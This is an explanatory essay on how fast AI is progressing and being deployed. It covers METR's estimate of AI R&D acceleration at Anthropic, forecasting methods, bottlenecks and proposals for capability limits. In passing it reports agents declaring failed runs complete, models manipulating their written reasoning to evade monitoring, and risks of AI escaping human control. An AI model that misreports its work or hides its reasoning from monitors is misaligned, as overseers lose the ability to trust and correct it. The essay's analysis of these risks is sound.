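Amodei expected these limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less as it found ways around them, though physical laws would remain. His forecast that progress would be roughly ten times as fast already assumes a considerable slowdown, because millions of AI systems doing research, each thinking at least ten times as fast as a person, would otherwise be expected to speed it up far more.

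Clinical trials are a bottleneck that AI might partly get around. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need a lot of evidence to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. More effective drugs could therefore make trials smaller and quicker, but they could not shorten the wait to find out whether a drug causes harm after ten years.

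### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. This could make models much more capable before most institutions have adapted to the current ones.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

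| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that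 the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at about twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that week, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

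Cotra also explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice as much research labour. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four while computing power grows as before, better methods have to contribute three. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

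Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up will also buy more chips for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress in methods is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × chips<sup>0.45</sup>. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but that is separate from the compute used for experiments. One could still credit AI, since the company would have had less use for the chips without it. But on this account, a laboratory that could not buy more chips would speed up much less.

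METR's report changed the *AI 2027* group's forecasts a great deal. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

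They acknowledged that the report had greatly surprised them. They took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and less than three months earlier they had put the chance of that below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. Several of their new methods agree on 2027, but most of them extrapolate from the same recent acceleration, so they are not independent. If the true factor is nearer the bottom of METR's range, the forecast dates would move later again.

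### What research agents could not do

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, which no model could have seen, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for chips. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

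The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

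Two questions are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and developers have since released better models. But a repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures.

METR's own tests support the same conclusion. Its best-known measure is the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human would need. That length had been doubling about every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,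 its staff judged none of the results useful.

Real work may be harder for models than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have published on tasks inside their own companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores suggested that the best models in September could do tasks of about 27 hours 80% of the time. By Naam's ratios, the internal data suggest about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison is rough because employees may ask for things that no system could do. Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, has not published similar data.

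These results do not contradict METR's report on Anthropic. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, it must be speeding up work that used to take at least nine tenths of their time, because the rest still takes as long as before. That is possible if they spent most of their time on engineering and little on choosing questions and judging answers. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading laboratories' progress depends on open-ended research. If only a little does, AI progress could keep accelerating while people make the few decisions that need judgement. Otherwise, those decisions will become the bottleneck as everything else gets faster.

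### Learning quickly and proving it

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the AI system, so no improvement in its design can remove them. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, they say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". For example, new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies restrict for good reasons.

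AI Futures Project answers that this argument assumes AI will always need more data than people do. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so it argues that self-driving cars took decades because they learned inefficiently, which better AI could fix. An efficient learner might also discover a lot about society from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations, without running any experiments.

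That is a good answer about learning, but an institution also needs evidence that the system has learned. Human drivers have about one death per 100 million miles. The maker of a new driving system would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the system does no worse, however quickly it learned. That is more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. Injury data can provide evidence sooner because injuries are more common, and so can simulations if regulators trust them. Teenagers don't need to provide this kind of evidence because societies already know roughly how dangerous teenage drivers are.

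### Which bottlenecks would give way?

More capable AI seems most likely to remove the integration bottleneck. An agent that could learn an old claims database by using it, match customers' records and ask adjusters about their unwritten rules would do much of the work our insurer now pays engineers to do. A manager would still have to decide cases that company policy doesn't cover.

Checking AI work will probably get harder before it gets easier, because better agents will give the same reviewers more to check. Agents also don't reliably report their own failures. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, includes a test of ten models in the program Claude Code, in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Reviewers who can't rely on that message have to check everything, at least until errors become rare.

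A more reliable model would reduce the losses that liability law has to assign, but firms would also trust it with larger decisions, and one fault could still affect every user at once. Greater capability would not by itself determine whom an injured person could sue. A developer could resolve this by accepting the losses itself, as Waymo does by running its own taxis, and would be more willing to do so if its model were more reliable.

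Whether more capable AI would loosen an institutional rule depends on the rule's purpose. A hospital that wants proof of accuracy will relax its rule when it gets the proof. But a better driverless car threatens more of the jobs that Waymo's opponents want to protect, and schools that ban AI so that pupils do their own work would have a stronger reason to keep the ban.

More capable AI could ease or worsen the shortages of chips and electricity. It can help engineers write more efficient software and design better chips, but people will also use a model more if it can do more tasks, and researchers who work faster will want to run more experiments. Someone still has to build the electrical transformers and power lines. AI Futures Project concedes that AI will face more barriers in factories, especially where it needs robots, but doesn't think they are insurmountable.

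Many of the remaining obstacles are decisions by people who can say no. How long they keep refusing will depend partly on how much they lose by it. The competitive pressure Dafoe describes is strong for an insurer whose rivals pay claims within the hour, and stronger still for an army facing a better-equipped one. It is much weaker for New York, which can go without driverless taxis for years and lose little to other cities.

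## How can a forecast take bottlenecks into account?

Many AI forecasts predict when a model will be able to do a task. To predict when people will use it for that task, a forecaster also has to estimate how long the other steps will take, including decisions by people who can block its use.

### Forecasting one insurer's claims agent

The forecaster first needs a specific use and a threshold. "Insurers will adopt AI" is already true on some definitions and may be decades away on others. "Our insurer will let an agent pay at least half of its windscreen claims with no human review" is a prediction that somebody could check. The next job is to list the remaining steps, work out which can run at the same time, and give each a range. These ranges are invented:

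| Step | When it can start | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and connect the records | Now | 6–18 months |
| Agree a contract with the vendor | Now | 6–18 months |
| Satisfy the regulator | Now | 6–18 months |
| Run a trial in which a person checks every payment | After the first three steps | 6–12 months |
| Retrain the adjusters and hand over | After the trial | 2–6 months |

If every duration within a range is equally likely, each of the first three steps takes 12 months on average. But the trial has to wait for the slowest of them, which takes 15 months on average. The chance that all three finish within 12 months is only one in eight. Adding nine months for the trial and four for retraining gives a forecast of 28 months, compared with 25 if the forecaster had used the average for each step.

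The shortest times add up to 14 months and the longest to 36, but the steps would rarely all go well or all go badly. If the delays are independent, the total falls between about 24 and 32 months four times in five. But a scandal at another insurer could slow the contract, the regulator and the trial together, so a sensible range would be wider.

The forecaster should also ask what could remove a step. Suppose a better agent could use the old databases without preparation. The insurer would still have to wait for both the contract and the regulator's approval, and the slower of the two takes 14 months on average, so the forecast would fall only from 28 months to 27. If the vendor also offered a standard contract and the regulator had already approved the product, the forecast would fall to 13 months.

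Developers sometimes remove a step that slows adoption. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, on any given day almost a year after their release. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model for users automatically, and use rose sharply.

A step can also turn out to be impossible. If there is a 20% chance that the regulator will require a person to approve every payment, the chance of reaching the threshold within 32 months falls from about 90% to 72%.

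### Fitting a curve to the Census figures

Firms start at different times, so a forecast for a whole economy needs another method. The share of people or firms that have adopted a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the study of these curves to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted them to the spread of hybrid corn among American farms. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

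*s* = *K* / (1 + e<sup>−*r*(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *s* is the share of firms using the technology at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the speed of adoption, and *m* is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. The formula implies that ln(*s*/(*K* − *s*)) rises by the same amount every week, so two measurements of *s* and an assumed ceiling are enough to draw the curve.

In the Census Bureau's survey, use of AI rose from 17.3% of US firms to 24.6% in the 46 weeks to 4 October 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users rose from −1.565 to −1.120, or 0.00966 a week. At that rate, it reaches zero, when half of all firms use AI, after another 116 weeks, in December 2028. Going from half to 90% requires a further rise of 2.197, which takes 227 more weeks. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions, using the fortnightly figures that Kent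 Applied tabulates.

| Readings used | Ceiling | Passes 50% | Passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 weeks | 100% | December 2028 | May 2033 |
| All 46 weeks | 60% | December 2029 | Never |
| First 22 weeks only | 100% | November 2029 | June 2035 |
| Last 12 weeks only | 100% | March 2028 | February 2031 |

A curve with any ceiling above 24.6% can pass through both readings, so they are not enough to determine which ceiling is right. Small errors in the readings also change the forecast dates. If the last reading had been one percentage point lower, the first date in the table would move from December 2028 to May 2029.

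A curve fitted in April 2026, after 22 weeks, would have given 22.8% for early October, nearly two points too low. Firms' expectations did about as well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that last winter 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the actual figure between mid-May and late July was 20.6% to 21.8%. According to the Census Bureau, the share expecting to use it never exceeded 23% in the six months to early May, and that proved too low by October. Asking firms about their plans is therefore a useful check on a curve, at least over six months.

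For all these dates, a business counts as using AI if it has used it at all in the previous two weeks. A firm where one employee asked a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. More than half of the businesses in the St. Louis Fed's payments data were already paying for AI in September 2026, so "half of businesses use AI" could be a fact or a forecast for 2028, depending on the threshold.

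A logistic curve is also the wrong shape for predicting how much firms use AI. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity of use. One reason is that intensity has no obvious ceiling. For example, a household that already has electricity can keep buying appliances for decades.

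### Choosing a past technology for comparison

Forecasters can also look at how long similar technologies took to be adopted. They call a set of comparable past cases a *reference class*. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The 2008 working-paper version gave an average of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies and got an average of 41 years.

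This doesn't mean that AI will take 40 years to become common. The *adoption lag* in these studies is the delay before a technology arrives in a country, which the researchers infer from the shape of its later growth. The averages include many poor countries and vary widely between technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

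Lags have become shorter, and Comin and Hobijn found that this began long before computers. Among technologies invented before 1990, Fink and colleagues find that the lag falls by about 0.9% with each later year of invention, or about 60% over a century. The most recent figures probably exaggerate the trend. The data end in 2023, so 4G, which launched in 2009, could not have a lag of more than 14 years. The measure for 4G also counts everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Some newer technologies still had long lags, such as solar power, at 56 years from the first silicon cell.

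Getting technologies sooner has not always led countries to use them heavily. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in how soon they adopt technologies but widened in how much they use them.

Forecasts based on electricity, personal computers and smartphone apps give very different dates for AI because different steps held each technology back. US factories took about 36 years from their first electric motors to get half their power from electricity. Counting the same 36 years from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 gives 2058. Personal computers reached a quarter of workers within a few years of their launch, but official statistics still missed some of their benefits decades later. Apps can spread in weeks because people already own phones.

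A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram, Netflix and other services. Narayanan and Kapoor object that social networks are of little use until a user's friends join, and that Netflix started with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work.

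The best comparison depends on how AI is used. Apps are a reasonable guide to how fast people will try a new chatbot feature. Personal computers are a reasonable guide to how fast office workers will make a habit of using it. For an insurer rebuilding its claims department, the electrification of factories is a closer comparison, although the insurer doesn't have to write off an old building as factory owners did.

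### How a forecast from 2021 turned out

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an essay published over a year before ChatGPT, describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote it as a story, so some details were never confident predictions.

The technical parts of Kokotajlo's forecast were remarkably accurate. He expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots and then have models write notes to themselves before answering. He also expected that by 2025 companies would gain more from running models for longer than from making them bigger. For 2026, he wrote that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". He was wrong about how developers would train agents. He expected them to use games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding, maths and web research.

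*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous and seven were wrong. Accuracy fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The grader, who spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, thought the technical predictions had done better than those about society.

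Narayanan and Kapoor go further, calling the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but saying those about social effects mostly got even the direction wrong. The worst miss was propaganda. Kokotajlo expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split the internet into separate territories, including one for the Western left and another for the Western right. Interviewed in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he accepted that this was basically a miss but wondered whether some of the influence was hard to see. In the essay, he also predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024. According to the 2025 grading, only three of the chip factories that opened between 2022 and 2024 could make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

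But Kokotajlo denies having overestimated how fast AI would spread, and the record supports that. The essay predicted that AI products and stocks would boom in 2026 without accelerating world economic growth. Its 2023 entry said driverless cars did not seem to be coming soon, which looks too cautious now that Waymo operates in 15 cities. The essay's errors were mainly about what governments, political movements and manufacturers would do. "Technical" and "social" are therefore rather broad categories for judging deployment forecasts, since uptake is also social and Kokotajlo predicted it fairly well.

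Others who expected fast change have been too optimistic about business. *How did Leo do?*, which scored the forecasts of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called revenue the clearest miss. He had predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and in early spring the best figure was $60 billion. A commenter pointed out that the deadline was still months away.

### How predictions of slow change turned out

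Sceptics' claims should also be checked against later data. Apollo's chart suggesting that large firms were starting to abandon AI was out of date within a year. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 17% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis. If the questions are comparable, diagnostic use is growing faster than before but still slowly, even though most doctors now use AI for something.

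Narayanan and Kapoor did worse on AI research, where they said in the same essay that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Fourteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that speeding up researchers is still far from replacing them, and that their case rests on obstacles outside the laboratory. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives.

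Other predictions are still open. One is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Another is that the world of 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". The second is hard to score because it doesn't specify which changes would count against it. Predictions of this kind are also easy to get right, since most people's lives change little in most two-year periods. The grader of Kokotajlo's essay allowed for this by scoring each prediction for difficulty as well as accuracy, and a fair comparison of the two sides would have to do the same.

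Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail because, they argue, such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's assumptions. They also think people's choices could lead to very different futures. Their position is consistent, but it leaves fewer predictions to test.

### What would tell the two accounts apart?

Slow change so far is weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts because both predicted it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two groups published in Asterisk, says that the *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research. Until then, its forecast is much like Narayanan and Kapoor's. Tabarrok reports that the share of firms telling the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment went from 94.6% in early 2024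 to 95.7% two years later, which is consistent with both accounts.

To update on an observation, a forecaster can multiply the odds of one account over another by the observation's probability under the first account divided by its probability under the second. If the chance of no visible effect on national productivity by 2026 was 95% under the slow account and 85% under the fast one, seeing no effect multiplies the odds in favour of the slow account by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. A forecaster who had given the slow account a 50% chance should raise that to about 53%.

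The next table gives some observations that would count for more. The probabilities are illustrative guesses, and neither side has endorsed them.

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Latest figure | Chance if change is slow | Chance if change is fast | Effect on the odds of the fast account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of US firms used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | 45% | 65% | × 1.4 |
| Over 15% of US firms say AI changed their total employment in six months | 4.3% | 10% | 50% | × 5 |
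| Executives report an average productivity gain above 5% over three years | 0.29% | 3% | 40% | × 13 |

The share of firms using AI, though the most widely quoted number, is the least informative. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives forecast a 1.4% productivity gain over three years, which is much closer to the slow account. If the 5% gain failed to appear, the odds of the fast account would fall only to about 0.6 times their previous value, because on these numbers the gain has a less than even chance of appearing by 2028 even if the fast account is right. The last two observations overlap, since a firm that sells as much with fewer staff would contribute to both, so their factors of 5 and 13 should not be multiplied together.

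A better test would start from a proven capability, because otherwise slow adoption might only mean that AI agents are not yet good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents, into a warning system that identifies when agents become good enough to transform a particular field. Suppose it found that agents could settle motor claims as reliably as adjusters. If most insurers then took five years to let them do so, that would strongly support the view that deployment is slow, whereas a delay of only six months would seriously weaken it.

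## Where does each account say to intervene?

Governments and companies have to choose policies before anyone knows which forecast is right. An *intervention point* is a stage between research and use where a decision can change the outcome. People who disagree about what sets the pace of AI deployment also disagree about which intervention points matter most.

| If the pace depends mainly on | Act on | Act when | Example |
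|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Laboratories and the chips they use | Before AI can automate AI research | A limit on how capable new models may be |
| Institutions | The places where people buy, license, insure and use AI | As each new use appears | A hospital's test of an alarm on its own patients |
| Momentum | Permits, loans and long contracts | Before companies commit the money | Conditions on a data centre's permit |
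| Disputed meanings | Definitions and technical standards | Before one group's version becomes the norm | Seats for patients on a standards committee |

People who think that capability sets the pace of deployment see the most urgent need to intervene. They expect models to improve very quickly once AI can do AI research by itself, so they think a regulator who waited for trouble to appear in hospitals would act too late. If institutions set the pace, a limit on laboratories looks clumsy, because it withholds a model from everyone to stop some people misusing it, whereas a medical regulator can forbid one use and allow another.

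The argument from momentum is that rules are harder to impose once a project is under way. Suppose a county wants a data centre to use a fifth less electricity on the hottest afternoons. A developer that knows this before construction can buy batteries or plan for slower work. Once the developer has borrowed $10 billion and leased out every chip for years, the same rule would break contracts, and its lenders, tenant and chip supplier would all have reason to fight it.

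The definitions in a technical standard can settle a question before a regulator considers it. If vendors alone write the standard for insurance claims software, they may define accuracy as agreement with adjusters' past decisions, so an agent that repeats an old injustice would pass. Policyholders might add a test of how quickly a customer can reach a person after a claim is refused. Inviting them helps only if they can change the text. Including more groups also carries a risk, since an established profession can use its seat to keep competitors out.

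### The Collingridge dilemma

Early action has to rely on guesses, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and now known as the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that a technology's social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology" (quoted by Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so embedded in the economy and society that it is extremely difficult to control.

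*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it and expand its use. Those same steps give it customers, investors and trained staff, so problems tend to become harder to fix as a government learns what they are.

The dilemma is weaker for some parts of AI than for others. Character Technologies stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 by changing its software, long after the app had become popular. The change did nothing for people the app had already harmed, but it was far easier than rewiring London. A data centre with a ten-year lease or a company whose programmers no longer understand their own code is harder to redirect.

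*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that the Collingridge dilemma is a true dilemma. One reason to agree is that knowledge and control both change by degrees, so a government can try to lengthen the period in which it has some of each. It can run trials to learn sooner, and use short contracts and trained backup staff to keep control for longer. Collingridge preferred to preserve control, and thought it more important to keep a technology changeable after it has spread than to predict its effects. But the problem is worse for anyone who expects superintelligence to escape human control, because there might be no chance to correct the mistake later, even at great expense.

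### A chart with two axes

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a non-profit that will study AI progress and the bottlenecks to its effects. They explained its position with a chart of four views, sorted by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, those bottlenecks, both or neither.

| | Bottlenecks matter less | Bottlenecks matter a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **AI could transform society** | Technological determinism: superintelligence will sweep the obstacles away | STABL's view: change will come at the speed of people and organisations, and institutions need serious reform |
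| **AI is less important than that** | Neither matters much | Existing institutions are fixed points, and technology must fit them |

According to Kapoor and colleagues, some of the AI industry's strongest critics agree with many of its chief executives that capability determines what happens. These critics therefore concentrate on slowing advances in capability.

They say people who defend existing institutions are good at finding the regulations, professional norms and political pressure that limit AI's effects, and that delay can provide valuable time. But they object when these people treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and give the resistance to self-driving cars and the bans on AI legal advice as examples. They would rather ask what a bottleneck protects and whether a faster procedure could protect it as well, as they do with drug testing.

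They also want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, and call *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, the most neglected of them. Suppose a region's hospitals suffer ten cyberattacks a year, and each puts patient records out of use for ten days, 100 days in all. If the hospitals practise with backups and recover in two days, the loss falls to 20 days, whichever tools the attackers used. If restricting the newest models prevented half the attacks, the loss would fall to 50 days, but this benefit would shrink as freely available models caught up. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes such restrictions less attractive to them.

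In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose problems would be familiar ones such as inequality. They recommend resilience and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

### Replies from two corners

Those who want AI slowed can answer that nobody recovers from extinction or a permanent loss of control, so resilience cannot replace prevention. Resilience also takes time to build. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan published in July by AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. It would slow research, force laboratories to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. The group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

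This plan is only partly determinist, because it aims to give slow institutions time to prepare. The EU's new product liability rules, for example, took about two years to go from adoption to national law, and longer in some countries. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, legislators might have time for one such law, but if it arrived in 2040, they could pass one, see where it failed and amend it more than once.

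Some people inside the AI labs also want a slower pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a fourteen-year delay would need the cooperation of every country able to build such systems, and it would postpone any medicines those systems might have found.

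Defenders of existing protections have a good reply about self-driving cars. Kapoor and colleagues describe the cars as safer than human drivers, but the strongest evidence comes from Waymo and excludes freeways, where California banned Waymo's cars the day after the chart appeared. A taxi driver could add that faster approval would not replace a protected income, since passengers and Waymo would get most of the benefit. A protection may also be difficult to restore once companies have built businesses on its removal, so it is reasonable to ask reformers to prove their case first. That is a reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't justify a rule that no evidence could change.

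### Limits, auditors and a lawsuit

The most prominent American measures of late 2026 act on laboratories, though in different ways. Liability and insurance rules apply later, when companies sell and use AI.

| Measure | What it acts on | Who could enforce it | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Training of new models | Nobody yet | Models already in use |
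| Anthropic's proposed waiting period | Use of new models to build stronger ones | Nobody yet | Sales to customers |
| White House accord | Laboratories' internal controls | Nobody, as the commitments are voluntary | Customers' use of AI |
| Suit by Public Citizen and others | Development of the most advanced models | A California court, if they win | Developers they did not sue |

Pachocki proposed the capability limits in November, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *N* tokens, then:

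perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Laboratories would agree not to go below a certain *loss* until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options, and a loss of about 1.39.

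On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that limits on superintelligence are needed to keep people in control, though they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September had "a real competitive cost". But the proposal does not set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. The commentator Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

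That verdict is fair to the current text, but the first threshold could restrict laboratories soon if they took it seriously. It would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but Pachocki warns that this is becoming less dependable (Fortune, 2026). Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

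Anthropic objects to the choice of measure. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, responded on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out:

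- Loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A laboratory could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
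- Laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI departing from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

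Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but researchers can test a model only after training it, whereas they can forecast its loss beforehand. Kaplan suggests combining the measures with a proposal by Amodei that a laboratory wait for a period after training a new model before using its most advanced internal models to develop stronger AI.

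A government could instead cap the computation used to train any one model. But a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not have restricted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, because they used fewer. A cap would also be hard to check. If the chips at Colossus 2 ran at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two days, so an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

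The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, relies on auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Whoever writes the minimum standards for internal controls will decide much of what the audits can find. Those standards are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have any to apply.

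An auditor needs the right to disclose that a company has redacted evidence and to say whether the audit's findings depend on it. METR had this right when Anthropic redacted evidence in METR's study of the company. Such arrangements let outsiders see more than they publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It also proposes publishing figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

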